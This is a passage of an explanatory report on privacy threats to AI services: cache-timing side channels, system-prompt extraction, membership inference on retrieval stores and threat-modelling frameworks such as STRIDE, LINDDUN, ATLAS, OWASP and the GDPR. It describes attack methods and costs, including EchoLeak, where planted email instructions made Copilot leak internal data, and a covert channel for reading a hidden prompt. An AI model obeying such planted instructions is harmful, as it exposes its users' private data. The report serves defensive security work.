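Block size does not affect the last row. Suppose the charity's website turns a form into a standard sentence containing the tenant's reference number and one of six reasons for contact. A landlord who knows the number needs at most six requests to learn why she wrote. If she describes her week in her own words instead, he has almost no chance of guessing the text. Sun and colleagues point out that a cache hit never identifies an account, only that somebody sharing the cache sent the text, but a reference number in the text can still identify the tenant.

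The landlord also has to match everything that comes before her message. The charity's server adds the same system prompt to every conversation, including his, and this usually supplies most of the minimum length that caching requires (1,024 tokens on OpenAI's newer models, 512 on Anthropic's newest). But if the server puts her retrieved case notes ahead of her message, his prompt won't match hers.

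#### Recovering text piece by piece

An attacker who knows part of a prompt can try to extend it by testing candidates for the next token and keeping the one that produces a cache hit. Researchers have done this on servers they control. EarlyBird recovered whole prompts when the cache matched prompts one token at a time, an option that recent versions of vLLM no longer offer. InputSnatch guesses the fields of a template one at a time. In a medical setting, it recovered the disease 62% of the time but the description of symptoms only 13.5% of the time, because the wording of symptoms varies more.

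There is much less evidence that these attacks work against commercial services. Gu and colleagues were unable to extract prompts token by token, although Fahey writes that they demonstrated this across major providers. Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a test text through one production route, but the text was their own and they knew what came before it. It held 16 bits of information, or on average a choice among four options at each position. The researchers conclude that wider recovery depends on the precision of the token counts, stable routing, rate limits and the attacker's budget, and they warn operators not to treat these obstacles as security controls.

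Semantic caches store finished answers and return one when a new question is close enough in meaning, so an attacker only needs to guess a similar question. InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of the content in such caches across thirteen areas of law.

#### False hits and busy servers

An attacker who relies on timing will also get false hits. EarlyBird's classifier recognised 99% of cached prompts and misclassified 0.3% of uncached ones. At those rates, an attacker who tests 10,000 reference numbers, one of which is cached, should expect about 30 false hits along with the real one, a precision of about 3%. If he tests only the number he cares about, a hit is strong evidence that it is cached.

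Those rates come from favourable conditions. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that signal strength depends on prefix length, model size, hardware and server load. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured the effect of load on a vLLM server with real users. The AUC for telling cached from uncached prompts was 0.650 with ordinary traffic and fell to 0.531 when extra requests overlapped the probes about 61% of the time. Two extra clients caused most of the drop, and adding more had no clear further effect.

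Repeating the test recovers some of the accuracy. With ordinary traffic, the cached request was faster than its uncached partner in 79% of pairs, and with two extra clients in 63%. If the pairs were independent, a majority vote over nine of them would be right about 98% of the time in ordinary traffic and 80% on the busier server. A real attacker would have more trouble, since each probe puts his guess in the cache and he must wait for it to expire before repeating the test. Abu Bakar studied one small model, mostly on one server. On a larger set-up with two GPUs, the signal was much stronger to begin with, though extra load weakened it too.

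### Separate caches or disguised timing

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. This removes the signal altogether, but the service loses the savings from shared system prompts. Addagada proposes separating users only from the point where their prompts diverge. The software mixes a secret value for each user into the cache's index at that point, so their prompts never match in the cache beyond it. Extrapolating from timings on a real server, Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the speed advantage with a 2,000-token shared opening and a 119-token private part, but the defence was tested only in simulation. Sun and colleagues modelled a similar split on 5,713 recorded agent requests and found that it raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

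*Mirage* (2026) keeps sensitive prefixes in the shared cache and disguises reply times when the pattern of requests looks like probing. This preserves more of the savings, but a landlord who sends one guess about one tenant produces hardly any pattern to detect. Disguising reply times also doesn't help if the service reports the number of cached tokens.

None of these methods protects a semantic cache, because secret values in the index don't change how similar two questions are. The operator has to keep a separate store of answers for each user.

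### System prompts

An attacker can recover text from the model's own input by asking for it. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite success rates of over 60% in some settings for attacks that extract the system prompt. The attacker needs only the ordinary chat access described earlier for *Just Ask*.

An attacker may struggle to tell whether a supposedly leaked prompt is real or invented. Sun and colleagues note that the attacker can send the prompt to the service and see whether it is already cached. A hit confirms that somebody is using exactly that text, but a miss proves little because one wrong comma would cause it. The test works only if the attacker and the prompt's owner share a cache.

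Access control can't hide a system prompt from the people who talk to the assistant, because the model has to process the instructions in the same context as the user's messages. Developers can make extraction harder by training the model to refuse requests for the prompt or by filtering output that repeats long passages of it. They still shouldn't put anything in the prompt that would do damage if a user saw it. Passwords belong in software that the model calls, outside the model's context.

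### Retrieved documents and stored memories

Extracting a file from a document store takes an extra step, because the attacker has to write a question that makes the search fetch the file before getting the model to repeat it. Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that attacks on these systems often depend on jailbreaks or unnatural queries. Simple detectors catch many of these attacks, and rewriting the question before the search can break them.

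Extracting a retrieved document is a leak only if the user isn't allowed to read it. If the search returns only documents that the user could open anyway, he gains nothing by making the model recite them. The serious cases arise when the search runs with the assistant's permissions instead of the user's, so that a landlord's question can retrieve his tenant's case notes. The model may then reveal the notes in reply to an ordinary question, without any attack. Checking the user's permissions before the search returns anything prevents this. Instructing the model to keep other people's files private is a poor substitute, because the files are already in the model's context.

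Agent memory raises the same problem. An agent with memory saves notes from earlier conversations or tasks and searches them when a new request arrives, so its memory is a document store that the agent writes itself. If an operator keeps one memory for all users, one user's questions can retrieve another user's past requests. Mireshghallah and Li's count of papers found relatively little research on this.

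### Membership in a document store

Sometimes the attacker has a document and wants to know whether the store contains it. A former partner might have a copy of a complaint and want to know whether the victim gave it to the charity.

S2MIA, a published attack, tests whether a document is in an assistant's retrieval store. The attacker asks the assistant about the first half of the document. If the store contains the document, the search will probably fetch it and the answer will follow its wording. If not, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The attack scores how much the answer's wording overlaps with the whole document, along with the answer's perplexity, which should be lower when the model is working from the text.

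Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the attack on four sets of questions and answers.

| Data set | AUC |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.577 |
| NQ-Open (real Google searches) | 0.662 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 0.858 |
| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 0.895 |

The attack probably does badly on trivia because a model can answer many of the questions without the document. If so, private files would be easier to detect, since the model couldn't answer questions about their contents without them.

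They also varied the model, the search method, the prompt wording and other factors, but most of those comparisons are hard to interpret. Six experiments appear to include the same baseline configuration, and its AUC ranges from 0.620 to 0.690 across them. The four prompt styles differed by only 0.054, which is less than the baseline's spread of 0.070.

Makhlouf and colleagues describe an attacker who can only query the system and holds no sample from the store, yet the attack trains its classifier on known members and non-members. An outsider might write the non-members himself, but he would need another source for the members, such as documents he had submitted. He also needs the answer's log-probabilities, which many services don't return.

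In a less demanding attack by Naseh and colleagues, the attacker writes 30 natural questions that can be answered only with the target document, and measures how well the assistant answers them. Because the questions look normal, detectors flagged them less often than queries from earlier attacks, by a factor of up to 76. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified about twice as many member documents as earlier ones, and it cost less than $0.02 per document. Testing 10,000 documents would therefore cost under $200, but the 300,000 questions would take more than 12 days at the limit of 1,000 an hour from the MIT example.

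Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied services that fetch worked examples and place them in the prompt. Their attacks worked even when the attacker had only a paraphrase of the text, and in many cases they outperformed three earlier attacks.

Testing whether a document is in a retrieval store is mostly easier than testing whether it was in the training data. The model has the full text of a retrieved document in its context when it answers, whereas a training document usually has only a small effect on the weights. The attacker doesn't need a reference model and can repeat the test later to see whether someone has added the document. Training with differential privacy doesn't protect documents in the store.

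The defender has advantages too. Besides deleting the file, the operator can log the questions and decide who may search for it.

### Text planted for the system to read

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never talk to the victim's assistant. He needs what the NIST taxonomy calls resource control, which can mean just sending an email that the assistant will read.

An attacker who plants instructions in a document can steal data only if the system follows them, has access to private data while reading them, and can send data somewhere the attacker can see. A summariser that reads a hostile web page has little to leak if it cannot see private files and shows its answer only to the user.

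EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could email an employee a message containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the message alongside internal documents, and the instructions could cause it to put internal information in a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers, so the case shows that the attack was possible in a major product, but not that criminals used it.

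Every permission check worked as designed. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, and she was allowed to read every document it fetched. The attacker got access by influencing a program that acted for her. Defences therefore have to restrict what the assistant does after reading untrusted text, for example by blocking automatic links to external sites or by requiring the user's approval before it sends anything.

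### Which leaks access control stops

| Leak | Does access control stop it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger's cache hit on another customer's prompt | Yes, if each customer has a separate cache |
| A cache hit between two users of the same company's assistant | Only if the company also separates its own users |
| A user who extracts the system prompt | No, because the model reads it in every user's conversation |
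| A user whose question retrieves someone else's file or memory | Yes, if the search checks the user's permissions first |
| A membership test on a file the user may not open | Yes, unless the service deliberately answers from such files |
| Instructions in a planted email | No, because the assistant acts with the victim's permissions |

The exception in the fifth row is the hardest case to design for. A charity might want its public assistant to answer general questions about evictions from its case notes without showing anyone the notes. Each answer then reveals a little about the notes, and the operator can't prevent this entirely without withholding the answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found traces of secrets even in answers that never mentioned them. Kulkarni and colleagues substantially reduced the leak from the stronger of their two attacks with an ensemble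 method, which combines answers from several prompts so that no single example has much influence. The operator could also limit the number of questions, or have staff write general guidance from the notes and let the assistant search only that.

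## How security teams use threat models

A housing charity can't fix all of these leaks at once, and only its AI supplier can fix some of them. Security teams decide what to fix first through a routine called threat modelling, which produces a written list of threats with somebody responsible for each.

### The procedure

Teams differ in the details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Draw the system. A data flow diagram shows the people, programs and data stores, with an arrow wherever data moves between them.
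2. Mark the trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parties that don't fully trust each other, such as from a tenant's phone to the charity's server.
3. Go through each arrow and store with a checklist and write down what could go wrong.
4. Rank the threats by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.
5. Choose a control for each threat, or record that the charity accepts the risk.
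6. Test the controls by trying the attacks.
7. Repeat the exercise when something changes, such as the model, the supplier or the files that the assistant can search.

Inference attacks are easy to miss in the first step, when the team diagrams how data moves through the system. Two tenants who share a prompt cache have no arrow between them, because neither sends the other anything. To find the leak, the team has to draw the cache as a store that both tenants write to and that each can partly read by timing replies. A similar problem arises when a model is fine-tuned on case notes. If the arrow out of training is labeled "weights", the diagram doesn't show that the model may have memorized some of the notes.

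The team also has to decide which side of a trust boundary the model is on. One answer, from the security firm NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), is to treat the model itself as a possible attacker. Anyone who controls text the model reads may be able to control the model, so a developer shouldn't give it access to anything an attacker shouldn't have. For the charity, this is another reason to run each search with the tenant's own permissions.

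An example from the same paper shows why limiting what users see is not enough to protect a hidden prompt. A program asks a model whether a joke is funny and shows the user only "funny" or "unfunny". The attacker submits a joke containing an instruction to answer "funny" if the hidden prompt begins with a letter from A to M. Each reply halves the possibilities, so seven replies can identify one of the 95 characters on a standard keyboard. A prompt of 1,000 characters would take 7,000 replies, or seven hours at the limit of 1,000 queries an hour in the MIT example. The model will sometimes answer wrongly, and asking each question three times to catch errors would raise the total to 21 hours. A team that looked only at the two possible outputs would probably mark this arrow as harmless.

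Ranking threats is often the crudest step. Many teams score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a rare disaster and a daily nuisance can both score 5. The score for an inference attack also depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. A landlord who has a tenant's reference number needs at most six guesses to learn from a shared cache why she wrote, while one without it may need millions. Two colleagues may score "cache probing" differently because they assume different attacker knowledge, so the team should record that assumption next to the score.

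### STRIDE and LINDDUN

The best-known checklist for the third step is STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a kind of security threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A landlord logs in as his tenant |
| Tampering | Altering data | He plants text in the files the assistant searches |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | An employee denies opening a file |
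| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | His question retrieves the tenant's notes |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | He floods the assistant with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | A planted email makes the assistant act with an employee's permissions |

Almost all inference attacks fall under information disclosure, so a team must use one heading to think of notes the model has memorized, cache timing and packet sizes. That heading doesn't explain how an attacker would exploit any of them.

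LINDDUN, a privacy checklist first published in 2011, divides the subject more finely.

| Threat | Meaning | Example at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting separate data about one person | A landlord matches a tenant's forum posts to a complaint |
| Identifying | Working out who someone is | A reader names the client in a nameless case note |
| Non-repudiation | Leaving a person unable to deny something | A stored chat proves that a tenant asked about parole |
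| Detecting | Learning that someone is involved without reading the data | The café owner sees that a customer is contacting the charity |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | The server sends the AI company a whole file to answer a question about one letter |
| Unawareness | Leaving people uninformed or without a say | Tenants don't know that their chats will be used for training |
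| Non-compliance | Breaking the law or a policy | The charity keeps chats after its own deadline for deleting them |

The two checklists conflict on logging, because STRIDE counts a user's ability to deny what she did as a threat, while LINDDUN counts her inability to deny it as one. A detailed log of conversations protects the charity from dishonest users but puts honest users at risk, so a team that uses only STRIDE may record far more than it should.

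### Adding attacks on models to LINDDUN

*PriMod4AI*, a paper by Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues for a security workshop in February 2026, argues that LINDDUN misses attacks on the model itself. Its main examples are membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs training data, or a sensitive part of it, from a model's outputs.

The claim is a little too strong, because LINDDUN's "detecting" category describes membership inference quite well. In the HIV example, knowing that a neighbour's record is in the training set is enough to learn the diagnosis. But Savaliya and colleagues also point out that analysts mainly use LINDDUN at the design stage, when they have only a diagram. What a model memorizes depends on training, so a diagram can't show it. An analyst could put membership inference under "detecting", but would first have to know about the attack.

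The PriMod4AI tool uses two databases, one made from the LINDDUN privacy framework and the other from about 30 publications on attacks against AI models. The analyst describes each arrow in the system's data-flow diagram by its source, destination, type of data, sensitivity and stage in the system's life. The software finds the seven most relevant passages in the two databases and gives them to a language model, which writes a list of threats with a justification and a LINDDUN category for each. For an arrow in a face-login system, the list included unencrypted transfer, from LINDDUN, and model inversion, from the second database.

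#### How well the tool worked

Savaliya and colleagues tried PriMod4AI with two open language models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, on a face-login system and a self-driving car, but not on a chatbot.

The PriMod4AI paper first compares its tool with PILLAR, an earlier tool that uses a language model to apply ordinary LINDDUN. For each arrow in the data flow diagram, each tool can flag any of the seven LINDDUN categories. The table shows how many of PILLAR's flags PriMod4AI also raised, and the share of all possible flags that PriMod4AI raised.

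| System and model | All possible flags raised | PILLAR's flags matched |
|---|---|---|
| Face login, GPT-OSS | 82.1% | 85.0% |
| Face login, Llama 3.1 | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| Self-driving car, GPT-OSS | 81.1% | 85.2% |
| Self-driving car, Llama 3.1 | 71.3% | 80.2% |

A tool that raised 82% of all possible flags at random would match about 82% of PILLAR's flags. PriMod4AI matched only three to nine percentage points more than that, so the comparison shows very little beyond both tools flagging most things. Savaliya and colleagues say they don't treat PILLAR as the correct answer. A list that flags four-fifths of everything also leaves the analyst to rank the threats, which is the hard part.

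The second test covered the added attacks on models. No expert had listed the true threats, so the researchers measured how often the two language models agreed on whether a threat was present. They agreed in 78.2% of cases for face login and 71.5% for the car. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Savaliya and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 and 0.69, which can't be right for a yes-or-no label. When two raters agree 78.2% of the time, their chance agreement is at least about 48%, so kappa can't exceed 0.58. For the car, the maximum is 0.47. These maximums would mean moderate agreement.

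Even moderate agreement is hard to interpret. The software treated two threats as the same if more than a fifth of the distinct words in their names matched. This rule would merge "membership inference attack" and "attribute inference attack", which are different attacks but share two of four words. The two language models also read passages from the same databases, which would make them agree whether or not the threats were real. Savaliya and colleagues acknowledge that they need experts to check the results.

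PriMod4AI may still be useful as a reminder, but its output has no field for the attacker's access, knowledge or resources. It therefore helps with the third step of the procedure and leaves most of the threat model unwritten.

### Inference attacks in MITRE ATLAS

A security team can consult a public list of attacks instead of writing its own. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (ways of reaching them), and includes defences and case studies.

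The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 84 in November, and had reached version 5.4.0 by February 2026, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced in May that MITRE had moved to monthly releases, and that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore give the version number.

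Much of the growth in ATLAS concerns agents and retrieval. The techniques added in September 2025 included poisoning an agent's memory, collecting data from retrieval databases and sending stolen data out through an agent's tools. Mireshghallah and Li found that academic papers have concentrated on training data, so ATLAS may be the better place to look for the other risks.

The short entry on membership inference, as reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Infer Training Data Membership*, says an attacker may infer whether a sample was in the training data, or "global characteristics" of that data. The attacker may use a shadow model, which is a kind of reference model, or statistics of the target model's prediction scores. The entry on AI model inference API access adds that the attacker may be a legitimate user. The membership entry doesn't state how many queries the attack takes, how often it wrongly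 flags a non-member, or that the attacker must already have a copy of the record.

The entry also combines two attacks that need different defences. Inferring a global characteristic of the training data is property inference, which differential privacy doesn't prevent, so a hospital that trained with differential privacy and ticked off the entry would have dealt with only one of the two attacks.

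#### Evidence that an attack is real

Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS has rated the evidence for each technique (*Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique works, "demonstrated" means it worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it.

PromptRiskDB's *Infer Training Data Membership*, a page on an independent site that copies ATLAS data, gives membership inference the lowest rating, "feasible", and lists no case studies. The same site rates the broader technique, exfiltration through a model's API, as "realized", but that technique also includes copying the model itself, so the rating doesn't show that anyone has used membership inference in a real attack. A team that uses only the broader rating to rank threats will overstate the evidence for membership inference.

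The entry has three defences: logging requests, limiting the number of queries, and making the output less precise, for example by rounding scores. None of them affects an attacker who has downloaded the weights and doesn't need the provider's service. Removing scores also fails against the quiz attack by Chen, Ma and colleagues. At four questions per record, a limit of 1,000 queries an hour would still let an attacker test 250 people an hour.

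MITRE has also begun to help teams with testing. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that let a company imitate an attack on its own system. The first ones cover prompt injection against chatbots, so a team that wants to test for membership inference or cache probing will have to take its methods from the research.

### Inference attacks in the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its top-ten lists of software risks, published a new list for language-model applications in August 2026. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours and mappings to ATLAS and NIST's frameworks.

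No item on the list is specifically about inference attacks. They are spread over at least three:

- Sensitive information disclosure, in second place, covers private data that reaches someone through an unauthorised channel.
- Hidden context exposure, in eighth place, covers system prompts, retrieved text and descriptions of the model's tools.
- Vector and embedding weaknesses, in ninth place, covers the numerical indexes that retrieval systems search.

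In the previous edition of OWASP's list, the full entry for the second-ranked item, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, names model inversion but not membership inference. Its example is Proof Pudding, a 2019 attack on an email filter that was not a language model. The entry's suggested defences include removing personal data before training, limiting access, adding noise, training on decentralised data and computing on encrypted data. Readers have to work out which attacker each defence stops. Training on decentralised data keeps the original records on separate machines, but the model can still memorise them. Computing on encrypted data hides a user's question from the company running the model, but does not prevent the answer from revealing someone else's record.

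The 2026 edition covers context better. The previous edition's entry covered only leaked system prompts. According to the training company SecureFlag, the new entry includes hidden text that an attacker infers or reconstructs, so it would cover the joke-rating attack, in which the model never prints the prompt. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". This is sound advice for a system prompt, but a charity can't follow it completely for case notes, because the assistant has to read them to help the tenant.

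The table sets the two catalogues against the six parts of a threat model.

| Part of the threat model | ATLAS on membership inference | OWASP on information disclosure (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Membership, or facts about the whole dataset | Any sensitive information |
| Access | Use of the model's API, from a related entry | Nothing specific |
| Knowledge | A shadow model or prediction scores | Nothing specific |
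| Resources | No figure, though it suggests query limits | No figure |
| Measure of success | None | None |
| Out of bounds | Nothing | Nothing |

Both catalogues have to serve thousands of organisations whose attackers differ. A team can use them as a reminder that an attack exists, but it has to decide for itself whether its own landlords, employees or competitors could carry it out.

### What attackers have done so far

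OWASP based earlier editions of the list on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, such disclosure typically happens when people accidentally enter private data into a model and it later appears in other users' conversations. The high ranking is therefore a reason to worry about leaks in general, but it is not evidence that attackers use membership inference or timing.

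Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to companies defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but recorded incidents would also be rare if attackers seldom tried it.

#### The argument about real attackers

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that this second explanation is true of most attacks in the academic literature. A gradient shows how a model's output would change with each small change to the input, and many published attacks use it to find the most effective change. In one of the paper's case studies, phishing pages got past a commercial detector through tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The paper asks researchers to describe attackers precisely and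 to consider what each attack costs, since a criminal will usually take the cheapest route.

Security teams can also judge an inference attack by comparing its cost with that of other ways to get the same information. LiRA needs 128 reference models, so a landlord who wants one tenant's notes would do better to trick an employee into revealing a password. But many published attacks are already cheap. Staab and colleagues needed one prompt to infer where someone lived, and testing whether a document was in a retrieval store cost less than two cents. Cost is a stronger reason to discount attacks that need a research laboratory.

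Surveys of practitioners partly support the claim that real attackers ignore the methods researchers study. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that 25 of the 28 organisations interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the six most-studied kinds of attack with the way 271 practitioners used AI. It finds that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume an attacker knows more than he usually would. The fairest response seems to be to keep these attacks in threat models but make more modest assumptions about who carries them out.

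Evidence about real attackers comes largely from fraud and spam, where successful attacks eventually become visible. A phishing email that gets past a filter, for example, reaches someone's inbox. But a landlord who infers from a tenant's posts that she is on parole leaves no trace in any company's logs, and she may never learn why he refused to renew her lease. Vulnerability databases don't capture such cases either, because they record faults in products, and there is no fault to record when a model does what its user asked. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore much weaker evidence that inference attacks are rare than that spam is rare.

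#### Documented leaks

Most known leaks from AI services had simpler causes than inference attacks. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers. Neither that bug nor the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot required an attacker to infer anything.

Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed passwords, found more than 12,000 working keys and other secrets in public training data, including the web archive Common Crawl, SC Media reports. A model trained on this data might have memorized some of them. But anyone can download Common Crawl and search it, which is easier than extracting a key from a model. The risk from the model would matter more once the keys were removed from the public copy.

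Listing faults does little to protect anyone unless the team also fixes them, and known faults can last a long time. SC Media cites a 2024 report by the testing company Cobalt, in which organisations had fixed only 21% of the AI-specific problems that testers found.

### What AI companies publish

An organisation that rents a model depends on its supplier's account of the risks. It can check the system card, a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its safety tests. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o reported tests of whether the model would guess personal traits from a speaker's voice, which is attribute inference. The company's o1 card, from the same year, reported that the model refused at or near 100% of the time when asked to reproduce training data.

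A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses a single request, but an attacker can keep trying. Ahmed and colleagues made 258 jailbreak attempts to extract *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model refused 99% of such attempts and each were independent, an attacker who tried 258 times would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. A model card that reports refusals should therefore also give the number of attempts, the kind of attack and whether the testers could see log-probabilities.

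VaultGemma's report is useful to a team writing a threat model because it gives epsilon, delta and the unit of protection, which the team can use to calculate a limit on any attacker's success.

#### When the provider is the attacker

Most services leave the provider's own staff out of the list of attackers, or rely on contracts and internal rules to restrain them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, includes them. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process itself, and Apple set five requirements for it:

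- The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the guarantees, so they don't depend on a policy.
- Apple's engineers have no special access that would let them see users' data, even during a serious failure.
- An attacker can't single out one user without trying to compromise the whole system.
- Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

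The fourth requirement must hold even against attackers who can tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre. To meet it, Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. The fifth requirement makes the third verifiable, because an iPhone will send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Outsiders still have to trust Apple's hardware and the researchers who inspect the code.

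Meta published a similar threat model in 2025 for Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. It covers insiders, suppliers and malicious users who target other users. The landlord probing a shared cache belongs in the last group, and blocking all of the provider's staff from accessing the data would not stop him.

Private computation protects a request while it is on the provider's servers. It can't stop a model from repeating something it memorized in training, and deleting a conversation after the reply doesn't change the size or timing of its packets. A charity that moved its assistant to such a service could rank dishonest staff at the AI company as a lower threat, but would still have to test what the café owner could learn from its network traffic.

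## Which attackers data protection law counts

An organisation that handles personal data in Europe has less freedom than others to leave an attacker out of its threat model and accept the risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any person whom somebody could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Regulators judge those means by objective factors such as cost, time and technology, including foreseeable advances. If nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

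A developer therefore has a strong reason to show that its model's weights are anonymous. If they aren't, the developer and every company that uses the model need a legal basis for using it, and must inform people, respect their rights and keep the model secure, according to *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority. A tenant's messages to a housing charity's assistant are personal data whatever the model's status, because the charity knows who the tenant is.

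### The legal test as a threat model

The "reasonably likely" test covers all six parts of a threat model. The table follows the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR.

| Part of the threat model | The legal test |
|---|---|
| Goal | To distinguish a person from others, which makes it possible to treat them differently |
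| Access | Anyone who has the data or is likely to get it, including without permission |
| Knowledge | Other information that the attacker has or could obtain |
| Resources | Cost, time and technology, now and in the foreseeable future |
| Measure of success | A likelihood of identification that is more than "insignificant" |
| Out of bounds | Methods that are impossible, take disproportionate effort or break a law that people obey in practice |

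The table gives no number for "insignificant", but the EDPB says a technique's answers must be precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently, so precision and the base rate matter. The insurer's attack on 200 candidates would clearly meet that standard, but the same attack on a whole town probably wouldn't, because nearly all of his flags were wrong.

The EDPB's list of people who might try to identify someone includes the organisation itself, whoever receives the data, rogue employees, journalists, police, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals, as well as the person's partner, friends, colleagues and neighbours. An organisation doesn't have to consider all of them every time. But Whiteout leaves an attacker who knows the victim's neighbours for later work, and a company in Europe would find that exclusion hard to defend.

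Several people can also contribute to one attack. In an example from the EDPB, a company can't re-identify anyone itself but could easily hire a firm that can, so the method still counts. Likewise, a former partner who remembers the wording of a complaint could give that wording to a friend who knows how to query a model.

The EDPB warns against ruling someone out as a potential attacker for lack of a motive, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. It lets organisations assume that people generally obey the law unless there is good evidence to the contrary, for example that nobody enforces a ban or that people have broken similar bans before. A contract carries less weight than a law, so an AI company can't rule out extraction just by forbidding it in its terms of service.

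### When a trained model is anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights. Authorities must therefore assess each model separately. A model designed to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

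For any other model, two likelihoods have to be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The EDPB uses "extraction" more narrowly than most research does, mainly to mean obtaining data from the model itself with little or no use of a query interface. The first condition therefore concerns a white-box attacker. Prompting a chatbot until it prints a phone number falls under the second condition, which is the only one that refusals and output filters help with. A developer that keeps its weights secret still has to consider the first condition, because outsiders might obtain them.

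Both likelihoods have to be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. Suppose a model is trained on data about 10,000 people, and an attacker has no chance of extracting anything about 9,999 of them but a 10% chance of extracting something about the remaining person. The average risk is one in 100,000, yet the model isn't anonymous. This requirement resembles the version of the membership game in which the adversary chooses the most exposed record.

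The EDPB expects authorities to examine how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it removed, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model. The developer's documents should describe the threat model, the test results, and who ran the tests and how. A developer whose documents don't support its claim that the model is anonymous may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

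The EDPB names attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation (reproducing training text), model inversion and reconstruction as attacks. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. But developers still have a lot of choice about how strong to make each attack. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the most refined attack with a retrained reference model identified about 14 times as many members as the simplest one. A developer could run either and truthfully report having tested for membership inference.

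### The French procedure for testing

CNIL (2025) finalised more detailed recommendations in July 2025. A developer works through them roughly as follows:

1. Look for signs that the model has memorized personal data. These include names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data.
2. If there are such signs, attack the model, starting with the easiest methods.
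3. When an attack succeeds, either assume that every type of personal data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or try harder attacks to measure the risk for each type.
4. Presume that the model is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for each type, as a decision tree from CNIL (2025) specifies.

A model that shows none of the signs in the first step may still be unsafe, and CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need attack tests.

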